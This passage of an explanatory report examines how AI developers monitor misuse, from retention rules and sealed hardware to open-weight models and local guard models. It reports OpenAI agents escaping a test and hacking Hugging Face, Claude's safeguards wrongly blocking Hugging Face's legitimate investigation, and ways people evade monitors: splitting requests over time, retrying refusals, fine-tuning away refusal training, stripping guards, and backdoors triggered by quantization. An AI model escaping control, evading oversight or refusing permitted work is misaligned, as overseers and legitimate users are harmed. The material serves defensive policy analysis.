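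Deleting ordinary conversations quickly and keeping only flagged ones for longer protects the ordinary ones from everyone, including hackers and courts. But if the classifier misses misuse at the time, a better classifier can't find it later because the text has been deleted.

Short retention also favours patient attackers. In the earlier example, ten messages that were each three times as common in harmful conversations raised the chance of harm from one in 100,000 to about 37%. If a user sends one such message every ten days and the developer deletes everything after 30 days, a monitor never has more than about three to assess at once, and its estimate never rises above about 0.03%. The developer could catch the patient attacker by keeping a running score instead of the text, but as with Anthropic's seven-year scores, nobody could check the score against the conversation.

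### Checks inside sealed hardware

A more ambitious approach lets software examine conversations that the company's employees cannot open. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the rest of the computer cannot read. A check for misuse could work like this:

1. The processor loads the classifier into the protected area, where it encrypts everything in memory.
2. It calculates a hash of the loaded software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. This is called attestation.
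3. The customer's computer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a version that outside experts have inspected. Only then does it send the key to the conversations.
4. The classifier reads the conversations and releases only a short result, such as "cyberattack, high severity".

Apple has used a similar design since 2024 to run AI requests from its devices on its own servers, and publishes the server software so that researchers can examine it. Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless, so the protection depends on people inspecting the program and on the hardware being secure. In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server, which the company running it has, could extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected systems with equipment costing less than $1,000.

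In its announcement of Private Safety Processing, OpenAI says its staff have no copy of the customer's keys, but software has to decrypt the conversations to examine them. The strength of the promise therefore depends on where that software runs and who can change it, and the announcement does not describe the hardware.

Sealed checks also prevent human review. On the invented chatbot, the first detector flags about 105 harmless conversations for every harmful one. If the company banned users based on these flags alone, nearly everyone it banned would be innocent. Either the detector has to be far more precise or someone outside the company has to look at the conversation. A bank can have its own security staff do this, but a person using a chatbot at home has no such staff.

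De Mello Barreto mentions a stronger method called homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. A provider could run the model and a classifier without learning what the user wrote. But the classifier's score would normally be encrypted too, so only the user could read it. The method is also far too slow for large models for now.

### An example of structured transparency

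The UK government's list recommended "structured transparency", which aims to let people learn only what they need from some data. In 2020, Andrew Trask and colleagues divided the idea into five requirements. Private Safety Processing meets some of them better than others.

- **Input privacy.** Whoever analyses the data should not see it. OpenAI's software reads the customer's conversations, but its staff do not.
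- **Output privacy.** The result should not reveal more than intended. OpenAI sees only the type and severity of a problem. Even this can be revealing, since a biological weapons alert from a small drug company might hint at what the company is researching.
- **Input verification.** The analyst should be able to trust the data. If the records are on the customer's own servers, OpenAI needs some way of knowing that a dishonest customer has not deleted the incriminating ones.
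- **Output verification.** People should be able to check that the result is right. The customer receives the full alert and can compare it with its own records, but OpenAI cannot make this comparison unless the customer shares them.
- **Flow governance.** The rules on who learns what should be hard to change. Customers need to know whether OpenAI could later make the signal more detailed without their consent.

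OpenAI's announcement mostly addresses the first two, but the other three matter more to anyone relying on the system to catch customers who lie.

### Should the law require monitoring?

In his commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, de Mello Barreto compares two models for a US law on catastrophic misuse, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. The first would require companies to report serious misuse they discover, without making them look for it. US law already treats child sexual abuse material this way. Courts have accepted this because the Constitution's Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and a company that chooses to search its own service is not acting for the government.

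The second model would require companies to keep records, as the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires of banks. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 1974, partly because it covered specific kinds of transactions and the government still needed legal process to see the records. But in 2018 the Court gave stronger protection to records of where a person's phone had been, because they reveal so much about someone's life. Since conversations with AI can reveal even more, de Mello Barreto thinks a law requiring companies to record all of them might be unconstitutional.

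He sees a weakness in the reporting model, because a company that must report what it finds has a reason not to look. Experience with child abuse images only partly supports this. OpenAI searches for them in every upload to its consumer services, although it has no duty to. But these images are illegal to possess, and no company wants to be known for storing them. A company has less to gain from finding users who ask suspicious questions about viruses. Systems like Private Safety Processing could also weaken a reporting law, even if they aren't meant to, because a company that receives only a category and a severity level has very little to report.

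De Mello Barreto suggests several safeguards for the recordkeeping model. Software would scan only for specific signs of catastrophic misuse, companies would delete the data after a set period, and the police could not use it for other purposes. Independent boards would watch for abuse, and users could sue if someone accessed their data improperly.

These limits are sensible, but the New York Times case, most of which happened after he wrote, shows that they are incomplete. Private companies obtained millions of ChatGPT conversations in a civil lawsuit, and limits on the police would not have stopped them. A recordkeeping law would also need to prevent litigants from demanding the records for unrelated purposes.

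Scanning only for specific signs would protect privacy, but it would miss attacks split into innocent-looking steps and methods nobody had thought to list. The bank model also encourages false alarms, because banks face penalties for failing to report suspicious activity and lose little by reporting an innocent customer. They filed about 4.6 million such reports in the US government's 2023 financial year. An AI company under the same pressure would probably report many harmless users too, and their chats would reveal far more about them than a list of payments would.

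## Why released weights are harder to monitor than an API

In September 2026, Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts, and used what it found to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic could do this partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer could not have seen their conversations or cut off their access.

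The UK Government limited its 2023 advice on misuse to models behind an API because of this difference. The table shows what a model's developer can do when users reach the model through the developer's own API, when another company hosts it, and when the user runs it locally.

| | Developer's own API | Another company hosts the model | User runs the model locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seeing prompts and outputs** | Can read all traffic, within its retention rules | Sees nothing unless the host shares it | Sees nothing |
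| **Filtering them** | Runs filters that users cannot remove | Can publish filters, but the host decides whether to run them | Can publish filters, but the user can remove them |
| **Identifying and banning users** | Can check identities, link accounts and close them | Can pass a tip to the host, which can ban the user | Usually does not know who the user is and has no account to close |
| **Updating safeguards** | Can change them for everyone at once | Can publish a new version, but the host decides when to switch | Can publish a new version, but the user can keep the old one |
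| **Withdrawing the model** | Can switch it off or restore an earlier version | Can ask the host to stop, and may be able to enforce a licence | Can stop offering downloads, but existing copies still work |

Whoever runs a released model gains most of the powers the developer has lost. That may be another company hosting the model, or it may be the user, who may also be the person misusing it.

A developer can also offer an open-weight model through its own API and monitor it there, but a user it bans can download the weights and keep using the model. Suppose the invented chatbot from earlier sections runs on such a model, and half of its 100 harmful conversations a day move to local copies. The first detector would still flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, so honest users would lose as much privacy as before, but it would catch about 48 harmful ones instead of 95. The same could happen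 to a closed model if an open-weight competitor were good enough for the people misusing it.

### Why the controls stop working

A program runs a model by loading the model's weights and doing the calculations. When that program runs on the user's computer, it can process the prompt and display the answer without contacting the developer. The developer could publish a program that reports usage back to them, but the weights work just as well in programs that don't.

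The developer also can't notice when someone keeps retrying refused requests on a private computer, because it sees none of the traffic. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, describes tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model occasionally refused hacking tasks, but the testers got past these refusals by asking again a few times. On an API, a series of refused requests gives the developer a reason to look at the account.

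Someone who runs a model locally can remove the filter that checks each prompt with a classifier. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider such filters valuable to release with a model but trivial for its users to disable. Refusal training is harder to remove because it is part of the weights, but further training can undo it. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

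People may not need to remove a model's safeguards to misuse it. According to The Decoder, British and American government testers found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not stop it from helping with exploits and offensive cyber operations.

The developer also can't take back a released model that turns out to be dangerous. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If that model had a serious flaw, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but anyone who benefited from the flaw could keep using the old one.

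Stopping downloads can still slow a model's spread, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. A developer can also release a safer replacement to make the dangerous model obsolete sooner. This should get most people to switch, since they want the best model they can get, but it will do much less to move people who want the old model because it is dangerous.

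### Enforcing a licence

A developer can prohibit harmful uses in the licence for its weights. To enforce the licence, it has to learn of a violation, show that someone used its model, identify that person and sue them in a court with jurisdiction over them. Local use makes the first three steps difficult, and the last may be impossible if the user is abroad. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, gives the example of Meta's models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly prohibited this.

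Many licences don't prohibit harmful uses. Standard software licences such as MIT and Apache mainly cover copyright and redistribution. The research organisation Epoch AI lists the weights of several leading models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, as unrestricted.

A licence is more useful against a company with assets and a reputation than against an anonymous user. A developer could require every commercial host to filter prompts and investigate misuse, and sue a host that did not. This would not affect local users, but it could prevent hosts from competing by offering less monitoring.

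### What hosts and sharing platforms can see

A company that hosts a released model can monitor its users much as a developer can on its own API. In 2023, Microsoft was already applying filters by default to the Llama 2 models it hosted. But a user banned by one host can often find the same model at another. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the companies that can host Chinese models, and says competition pushes the hosts' prices towards the cost of computing. Prices that low leave little money for human reviewers.

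Some cloud companies rent out computers on which customers can install whatever software they like. The company knows who pays and how much computing they use, but normally does not see their prompts. Monitoring a model run this way is therefore more like monitoring a locally run model than a hosted one.

A business that runs an open-weight model for its own staff has to do the monitoring itself. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn businesses about this. They add that someone may have altered the model before the business received it, so the original safeguards may be missing. They recommend checking the file's cryptographic signature, which can confirm that the developer published that file. Testing the model's behaviour can't confirm this, because a hidden change may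 affect its output only in response to a particular trigger.

Many people download weights from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. The platform can examine the files and their descriptions, but not how people use the models after downloading them. It can remove models that break its rules, though Casper and colleagues report that platforms struggle to identify these reliably. Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues.

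Researchers are developing ways to trace modified models. They can compare two sets of weights to see whether one came from the other, which could help a platform find altered copies of a model it has removed. Developers can also hide an identifying pattern in the weights. The UK AI Security Institute says people can get around these methods with some effort, but that the methods are still useful, just as fingerprints help investigators even though a careful criminal leaves none.

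### Watching for the results of misuse

If nobody can monitor the conversation, people can still look for harmful things the user does afterwards. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Banks can look for fraudulent payments, and companies that make synthetic DNA can refuse orders for dangerous sequences, whichever model the customer used.

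These checks don't require anyone to read private conversations, so they don't flag a novelist for asking a model about poisons. But they happen later than a check on the prompt, when the attack may already be under way, and they rarely reveal which model helped. They are a reasonable substitute for monitoring model use in cases of fraud, where an early victim's report can protect others, but a much worse one when a single successful attack could kill thousands of people.

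### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Open-weight models may therefore need more than four months to match the best closed models of that period. Epoch AI had estimated the lag at about three months in October 2025, so it has not steadily shrunk.

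The lag in hacking ability seems to be somewhat longer. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported results for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, the model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months before GLM-5.2. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

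The network result is weaker evidence because the institute has fewer such tests and its simulated networks had no active defenders. The figures also cover only hacking, so they don't show how far open-weight models trail in biology. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking. Epoch AI used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened since July.

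Open-weight models can be only a short time behind closed models and still be much less capable. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large advances in April. The UK AI Security Institute warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match those advances.

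But a model can be dangerous without being the most capable. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

Closed developers can keep a new ability under supervision only until open-weight models match it. If open-weight models are six months behind, people will be able to get similar help without monitoring after about six months. The UK AI Security Institute regards this period as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses.

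The largest open-weight models also need more powerful computers than most people own. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models' performance within a year. Until a model that runs on such a card catches up, many people who want that performance will have to use a host or rent a computer, which gives the provider a chance to check who they are.

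### The case for releasing weights

Many users choose a local model because no one monitors it. If a lawyer uses one to discuss a client's crimes, no reviewer at an AI company can read the conversation, and nobody can obtain it from the company in an unrelated lawsuit. Zero-retention contracts and sealed hardware offer some of this privacy, but users must still trust the provider or its technology, and individuals often can't get either option.

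Released weights also let outsiders examine a model properly. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a near-frontier model. The UK AI Security Institute needs weights for some of its research. Releasing classifiers such as Anthropic's, which CeSIA could not include in its tests, would let outsiders examine those too.

Another argument for releasing weights is that people should not have to depend on a few companies. A provider can raise its prices, change a model or withdraw it, but none of this affects a copy on someone else's computer. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models.

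Relying on a provider can also be dangerous when its safeguards block legitimate work. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face. According to CBS News, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable then blocked Hugging Face's attempts to take apart the attackers' software, apparently because they misclassified the investigation as an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. It needed an answer immediately, so an appeals process would have been little help.

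More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a public letter in July 2026 that made similar arguments and urged governments not to prohibit open weights. NVIDIA sells the chips that run open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in their success. Anthropic, which did not sign, has an interest in selling access to closed models.

Defenders of release also argue that critics should count only the risk that a new model adds. If a model writes convincing phishing emails but older models already do this well, releasing it may change little. The relevant quantity is:

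added risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took this approach in 2024 and recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict open weights for now.

Comparing a release with what is already available is the right way to judge it, but the comparison must include the chance of getting caught. An open-weight model may have no capability that a closed model lacks and still add risk, because people can use it without leaving a record. Judging each release separately can also hide a large total increase in risk. If ten releases each raise the chance of a serious attack by half a percentage point, every one may look acceptable, but together they raise it by five points.

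### The case for releasing in stages

A developer could release a model in stages, first offering it through an API, then giving the weights to selected researchers, and publishing them only if the results are reassuring. Casper and colleagues recommend this sort of staged release because the developer can look for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans.

Another proposal is to split a model so that one part runs on the user's computer and another on the developer's server. The user then couldn't run the whole model alone. But the two computers have to communicate for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Researchers don't yet know how hard that reconstruction would be for a large model.

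An API stage is good at revealing common misuse, such as spam, but can easily miss rare misuse. If one user in 100,000 wants help with a weapon, a trial with 20,000 users has an 82% chance of including no such user. People planning misuse can also wait for the weights if they know a release is coming. The developer therefore needs to test directly what a malicious user could do with the model, including with its safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

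Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which a developer releases a model more openly only when it has credible evidence that the risks are manageable. They point out that there is no common standard, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The EU's code of practice recognises that developers can't easily monitor open-weight models after release. It encourages them to focus on safeguards before release and on clear documentation and warnings for later users.

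Some Chinese developers became more cautious in 2026, when their government proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' hacking abilities. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3's security risks and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before releasing the weights in August. But GLM-5.3 later produced the Firefox attacks, so a careful review before release does not make a model harmless.

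Some supporters of open weights also accept testing. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, wants American companies to release more models and to have them independently evaluated for risk first. In exchange, the companies could cooperate on security without breaking competition law. Supporters and critics of open weights could therefore agree on testing, though they might still disagree about what to do with a model that fails.

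### Facts and values in dispute

People disagree about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Both have a point, since Hugging Face had skilled engineers who could use an open-weight model under pressure, and many hospitals have no such staff. Data on how quickly different organisations fix newly discovered weaknesses would help settle this.

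Writers also disagree about whether a government could keep a dangerous model out of circulation. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants the US to test open-weight models and ban those that fail. He quotes an objection from the reporter Tony Peng that weights spread around the world within minutes and a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy replies that people need a platform to download weights or a cloud company to run them, and that US law can reach both. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also thinks controls can still work after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

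MacCarthy's plan would probably stop most casual users, especially those who want to use models too large to run on a home computer. It would do much less to stop someone who already has a copy and the hardware to run it. A ban would be far more effective before the weights are published, while only the developer has them, but the US can impose one only on developers under its jurisdiction. MacCarthy therefore wants an agreement with China.

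He also argues, correctly, that people can strip the safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them. But a developer that offers fine-tuning through its own service can inspect the training data, monitor the resulting model and shut it down. The developer can do none of this when someone modifies a local copy.

The damage that unmonitored use has already done is the hardest fact to establish. Özcan and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The absence of such misuse is some evidence of safety, since a catastrophe would be hard to miss. But it is weak evidence about smaller crimes, because a victim of fraud rarely learns which model wrote the message, and even weaker evidence about models more capable than those of 2025.

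Better evidence would not settle every disagreement about releasing weights. Because nobody can recall released weights, some people want developers to prove that a model is safe before they publish it. Others think that anyone who wants to restrict a useful technology should first have to prove that it does harm. People also differ in how much they value privacy and independence from large companies. Two people could agree that a release would slightly raise the chance of a terrible attack, and one could still support the release because it would let millions of people use AI without a company reading what they write.

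## Oversight models for systems on the user's own machine

Someone who runs a model at home can still have its conversations checked without any company reading them. A second, smaller model on the same computer checks each prompt and output and flags what the chat program should block. This second model is called an oversight model, or a guard model if its developer publishes it for others to download and run. Meta released Llama Guard in 2023, and other developers followed its example. Companies also run guard models on servers, but some are small enough to run on a laptop or even a phone.

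### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a school runs an open-weight model and a guard model on its library computers. The school's written policy allows chemistry homework but not instructions for making weapons or poisons. A pupil asks for a short story in which a character explains how to make a poisonous gas.

1. The chat program holds the prompt back and sends it to the guard along with the policy.
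2. The guard treats the prompt as a request for fiction and returns the verdict "safe".
3. The program passes the prompt to the main model, which writes a story containing instructions that would work.
4. The program sends the prompt and the story to the guard together. This time the guard returns "unsafe" and the category for weapons.
5. The program discards the story and tells the pupil that it cannot show the answer. If the school wants a record, the program also adds a line to a log.

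The guard only returns a verdict, and the chat program does the blocking. If someone changes the program to ignore the verdict, the guard has no effect.

Checking the output caught what the first check missed, but each check can also refuse something harmless. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports Meta's measurements of this effect. When Llama Guard 3 filtered only prompts, Llama 3's rate of false refusals rose by 95%. Filtering only outputs raised it by 25%, and filtering both raised it by 102%, so a rate of 2% would become about 4%. If a program can run only one check, checking the output is better by this measure. But the computer then has to write the whole answer before the guard can reject it, while the user waits.

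The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes a version of the guard model Qwen3Guard that scores each token as the main model writes it. The program can therefore stop a bad answer partway through instead of waiting for the full text. The team found this version only modestly less accurate than the one that reads complete answers.

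### What guard models look for

Llama Guard 3 sorts harmful text into up to 14 fixed categories, including violent crime, child exploitation, self-harm and false information about elections. *ShieldGemma* (2024) lists only four for Google's guard: sexually explicit material, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech. Qwen3Guard has nine, including copyright violation, jailbreaks and "politically sensitive topics", a category that covers deliberate falsehoods about governments and historical events.

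Qwen3Guard can also label a text "controversial" when people might reasonably disagree about whether it is safe. To find examples for training, the Qwen team trained one strict model and one lenient model and applied the label where their classifications conflicted. Whoever installs the guard can treat controversial texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

A fixed list of categories may not suit every user. A poisons clinic routinely discusses overdoses, and a historian may need to write about disputed events. Pramod and colleagues add that guards often work only with their own categories, and that the guards they tested had no category for an agent following a hidden malicious instruction.

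OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard checks text against a policy the user supplies, rather than a fixed list of harms. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that users can run the model on their own machine, sending the policy in one message and the text to check in another. The model reasons about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict. A school could change its rules by editing a text file, whereas a guard model with trained categories would need new examples and more training. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests that a gaming forum could use the model to find posts about cheating, which no standard list of harms would include.

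Two public tests allow a rough comparison: ToxicChat, which consists of questions people put to an open-source chatbot, and the moderation set OpenAI released in 2022. The scores for gpt-oss-safeguard come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), and the Qwen team measured the rest.

| Guard model | Sizes (billions of parameters) | What it looks for | F1 on ToxicChat | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 set |
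|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1, 8 | Up to 14 categories | 0.538 (8B) | 0.795 (8B) |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | Fixed categories | 0.513 | 0.735 |
| ShieldGemma | 2, 9, 27 | 4 categories | 0.729 (27B) | 0.805 (27B) |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6, 4, 8 | 9 categories | 0.689 strict, 0.828 loose (8B) | 0.688 strict, 0.813 loose (8B) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20, 120 | Any written policy | 0.799 (20B) | 0.829 (20B) |

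Switching Qwen3Guard from strict to loose mode changes its ToxicChat score more than replacing it with most rival guards would. So a low score may only mean that the guard's developer and the people who labelled the test disagreed about what counts as harmful. OpenAI also had an advantage on its own test set, because it could give gpt-oss-safeguard the company's internal policies.

The Qwen team reports that its largest Qwen3Guard model averages an F1 of 0.900 across seven tests of English prompts, ahead of 0.870 for PolyGuard, the best competitor. But the team used whichever mode scored higher on each test. With one mode throughout, the average is about 0.863, slightly below PolyGuard's. Someone installing the guard has to choose one mode without knowing which will suit their users better.

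The results of other comparisons also depend on who ran them. Google found in 2024 that ShieldGemma outperformed Llama Guard, but in the Qwen team's later tests, ShieldGemma averaged about nine points less than Llama Guard 3. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* independently tested 14 guards. Qwen's 4-billion-parameter guard had the highest recall, at 84%, while some much larger guards missed most of the harmful text.

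In OpenAI's internal test, gpt-oss-safeguard was usually wrong about at least one policy when given several at once. The smaller version was right about all of them 43.6% of the time and the larger one 46.3%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, the tool OpenAI uses on its own services. OpenAI also warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning may include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy, so the school can't take a plausible explanation as proof that the model applied the rules correctly.

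Several newer guards are much smaller. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes one from Astroware AI with versions of 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. Astroware started from written rules, as Anthropic did with its constitutional classifiers. It paired each kind of harmful request with a similarly worded harmless one on the same topic, so that the guard would learn to recognise intent and not just alarming vocabulary. On the same seven tests that the Qwen team used, the smaller version averaged 0.909. It wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. Astroware argues that most of the apparent misses are labelling errors in the tests, but this is its own judgement. HaloGuard reads only prompts, so it could not have caught the pupil's story after the main model wrote it.

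According to *TRACE* (2026), YuFeng-XGuard has a version with 0.6 billion parameters that explains its verdicts and accepts categories defined by the user. OpenRouter's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's model of the same name, released in June, checks both text and images and covers 12 languages. People who want to write their own rules may therefore no longer need a guard as large as gpt-oss-safeguard, although these sources don't show that the smaller guards follow such rules as well as it does.

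### Memory and speed

A model's weights take up this much memory:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight / 8

People who run models at home often quantize them, which means rounding each weight from the usual 16 bits to 4. At 4 bits, a main model with 20 billion parameters needs about 10 GB, and a guard model with 1 billion needs about 0.5 GB. The guard model adds about 5% to the memory needed for weights, though both models also need working memory for the conversation.

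Using gpt-oss-safeguard-20b as the guard would take as much memory as the main model, bringing the total to about 20 GB. TechInformed reports that this guard fits on a 16 GB graphics card, but it would leave too little room for a main model of the same size.

A program could save memory by using the main model to check its own conversations. On the two public tests above, the ordinary gpt-oss-20b scored 0.759 and 0.787 when OpenAI used it as a classifier, about 0.04 below the specialised version. The lower scores could be acceptable to a user who wants the check. But a disguised request that gets past the model once may get past it again during the check, and anyone who tampers with the model's weights also changes the check.

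Phones have little memory to spare, and *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak et al., 2024) describes how Meta shrank its smallest guard model from 2.8 GB to 440 MB. Meta removed four of the model's 16 layers, stored the weights in 4 bits, and cut the output vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to the 20 needed for "safe", "unsafe" and the category. It then trained the smaller model to imitate a larger Llama Guard, which recovered some of the lost accuracy.

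The phone version of Meta's guard model took up to 2.5 seconds to start its answer on a Motorola phone. In Meta's internal tests, it wrongly flagged 8.4% of harmless English examples, compared with 4.0% for the 8-billion-parameter version. In German, the rates were 13.5% and 3.2%. A phone guard that is acceptable in English may therefore be more annoying for people who speak other languages.

Guards that run without a graphics processor typically make the user wait a few seconds, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026). Classifiers that don't generate text can be much faster. In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) trained one from ELECTRA, an older and much smaller language model. Their classifier averaged about 135 milliseconds per prompt on three Android phones.

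Nakka and colleagues were worried about an attacker who publishes a model that behaves well until someone quantizes it for a phone, and then answers harmful requests. A separate guard helps because the attacker hasn't altered it. They tested their guard on seven small models with 170 harmful instructions, both plain and disguised. Without it, three of the models answered over 80% of the plain instructions. The guard cut unsafe answers by at least 87% on average. But it checks only prompts, and an attacker who knew about it could look for wording that gets past it.

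### Where a flag can go

A flag raised on a developer's servers can lead to human review, a ban or a call to the police, but on a local machine, whoever sets up the guard decides whether anyone learns of the flag.

| Where the flag goes | What it can achieve | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere, beyond a block | Stops one answer and warns an honest user | Nothing, but the user can keep rewording the request |
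| A log on the machine | Lets the owner find repeated attempts and correct a bad threshold | A collection of the most sensitive prompts, to anyone who gets into the computer |
| A parent, school or employer | Lets someone who knows the user step in | Private questions, including harmless ones, to someone with power over the user |
| The model's developer | Can reveal patterns across many machines and lead to better safeguards | Conversations that the user may have kept local precisely to avoid this |

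Apple's Communication Safety, a widely used check, runs on a child's iPhone and keeps its results there. It examines pictures in Messages and some other apps, blurs any that appear to show nudity, and offers advice. Apple does not receive the pictures or learn that any were blurred. The company had planned to notify parents when a child under 13 still viewed or sent such a picture. It dropped the plan before release, after critics warned that it could endanger children with abusive parents or reveal that a child was gay.

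Google offers a check for adults, called Scam Detection, on some Pixel phones. If the user turns it on, a model on the phone listens to calls and warns the user when a caller talks like a fraudster. Google says the audio stays on the phone. Both companies' features show that a phone can check private material in real time without reporting anyone, though neither reads chatbot prompts.

Company systems with no internet connection can't use an online filter. Microsoft's *AI Guardrails Implementation in a Disconnected Environment*, a design record for high-security sites, chooses the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 as the filter for such systems, on condition that no data leaves the site. In Microsoft's tests, it typically took 0.02 seconds, missed 19% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 0.61% of harmless ones. The 8-billion-parameter version wrongly flagged only 0.2% but missed 38%. These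 percentages are rough because Microsoft's main test set has only 416 rows. The larger version had done better in Meta's tests, so a firm should test guards on traffic like its own before choosing one.

If those rates held at a firm whose staff send 20,000 prompts a day, ten of them harmful, the smaller guard would catch about eight and wrongly flag about 120. Reviewing all the flagged prompts at five minutes each would take more than ten hours a day. Blocking them without reporting them would avoid this work and protect employees' privacy, but nobody would notice an employee who kept trying. As a compromise, the program could count each employee's flags and show a reviewer the text only after several in one week.

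Sending flags to the developer is the hardest option to justify. The machine needs a connection, and the developer needs some way to identify the user before it can ban or report anyone. The developer could instead collect only totals, such as how many machines flagged a request about malware. These would help it improve the guard without learning who asked, but users could still block the reports or send false ones.

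### When the owner wants the check

If the owner of a machine wants the conversations on it checked, a local guard works about as well as its detector. A school can lock its library computers so that pupils can't uninstall the guard or start a different chat program. A firm can do the same with work laptops, and an app maker can build a guard into its product. Pupils and employees can still use their own phones, which are outside the school's or firm's system.

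The UK AI Security Institute says that even safeguards users can disable can prevent accidental harm, stop unsophisticated people from misusing a model, and save app makers from having to build their own. The second benefit matters because most people keep the default settings. If nine in ten people with harmful requests left a safeguard on, and it caught 81% of their requests, it would stop about 73% of harmful requests overall. But the people who removed it would probably include most of those with the skill to carry out a serious attack.

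### When the user is the one to stop

A user who controls the machine can remove the guard, however accurate it is, as they can with any filter on a local model. With gpt-oss-safeguard, they can also replace the policy with a sentence saying that everything is allowed.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Local AI Governance*, reaches the same conclusion about safeguards on machines whose users control the code. He also points out that outsiders cannot monitor a local model without hacking into the computer, and he counts this as a benefit because, for example, activists can plan without a company or government logging what they write. Any method that prevents criminals from removing a safeguard would also prevent activists from removing it.

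The two main proposals for keeping a safeguard in place are to build it into the weights, so that there is no separate program to delete, and to use hardware that runs the model only if the safeguard is present.

### Safeguards inside the weights

Refusal training is the usual safeguard inside a model's weights, but further training can undo it, and researchers have had little success so far in preventing this. The UK AI Security Institute reports that people can undo current methods in minutes with dozens of training examples. This is probably because refusal training teaches the model to withhold information without removing it from the weights.

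Filtering the training data prevents the model from learning dangerous material. Before training, the developer scans the texts and removes those on, for example, how to make biological weapons. An attacker then has to find the missing material and teach it to the model, which takes more data than switching off a refusal and some expertise.

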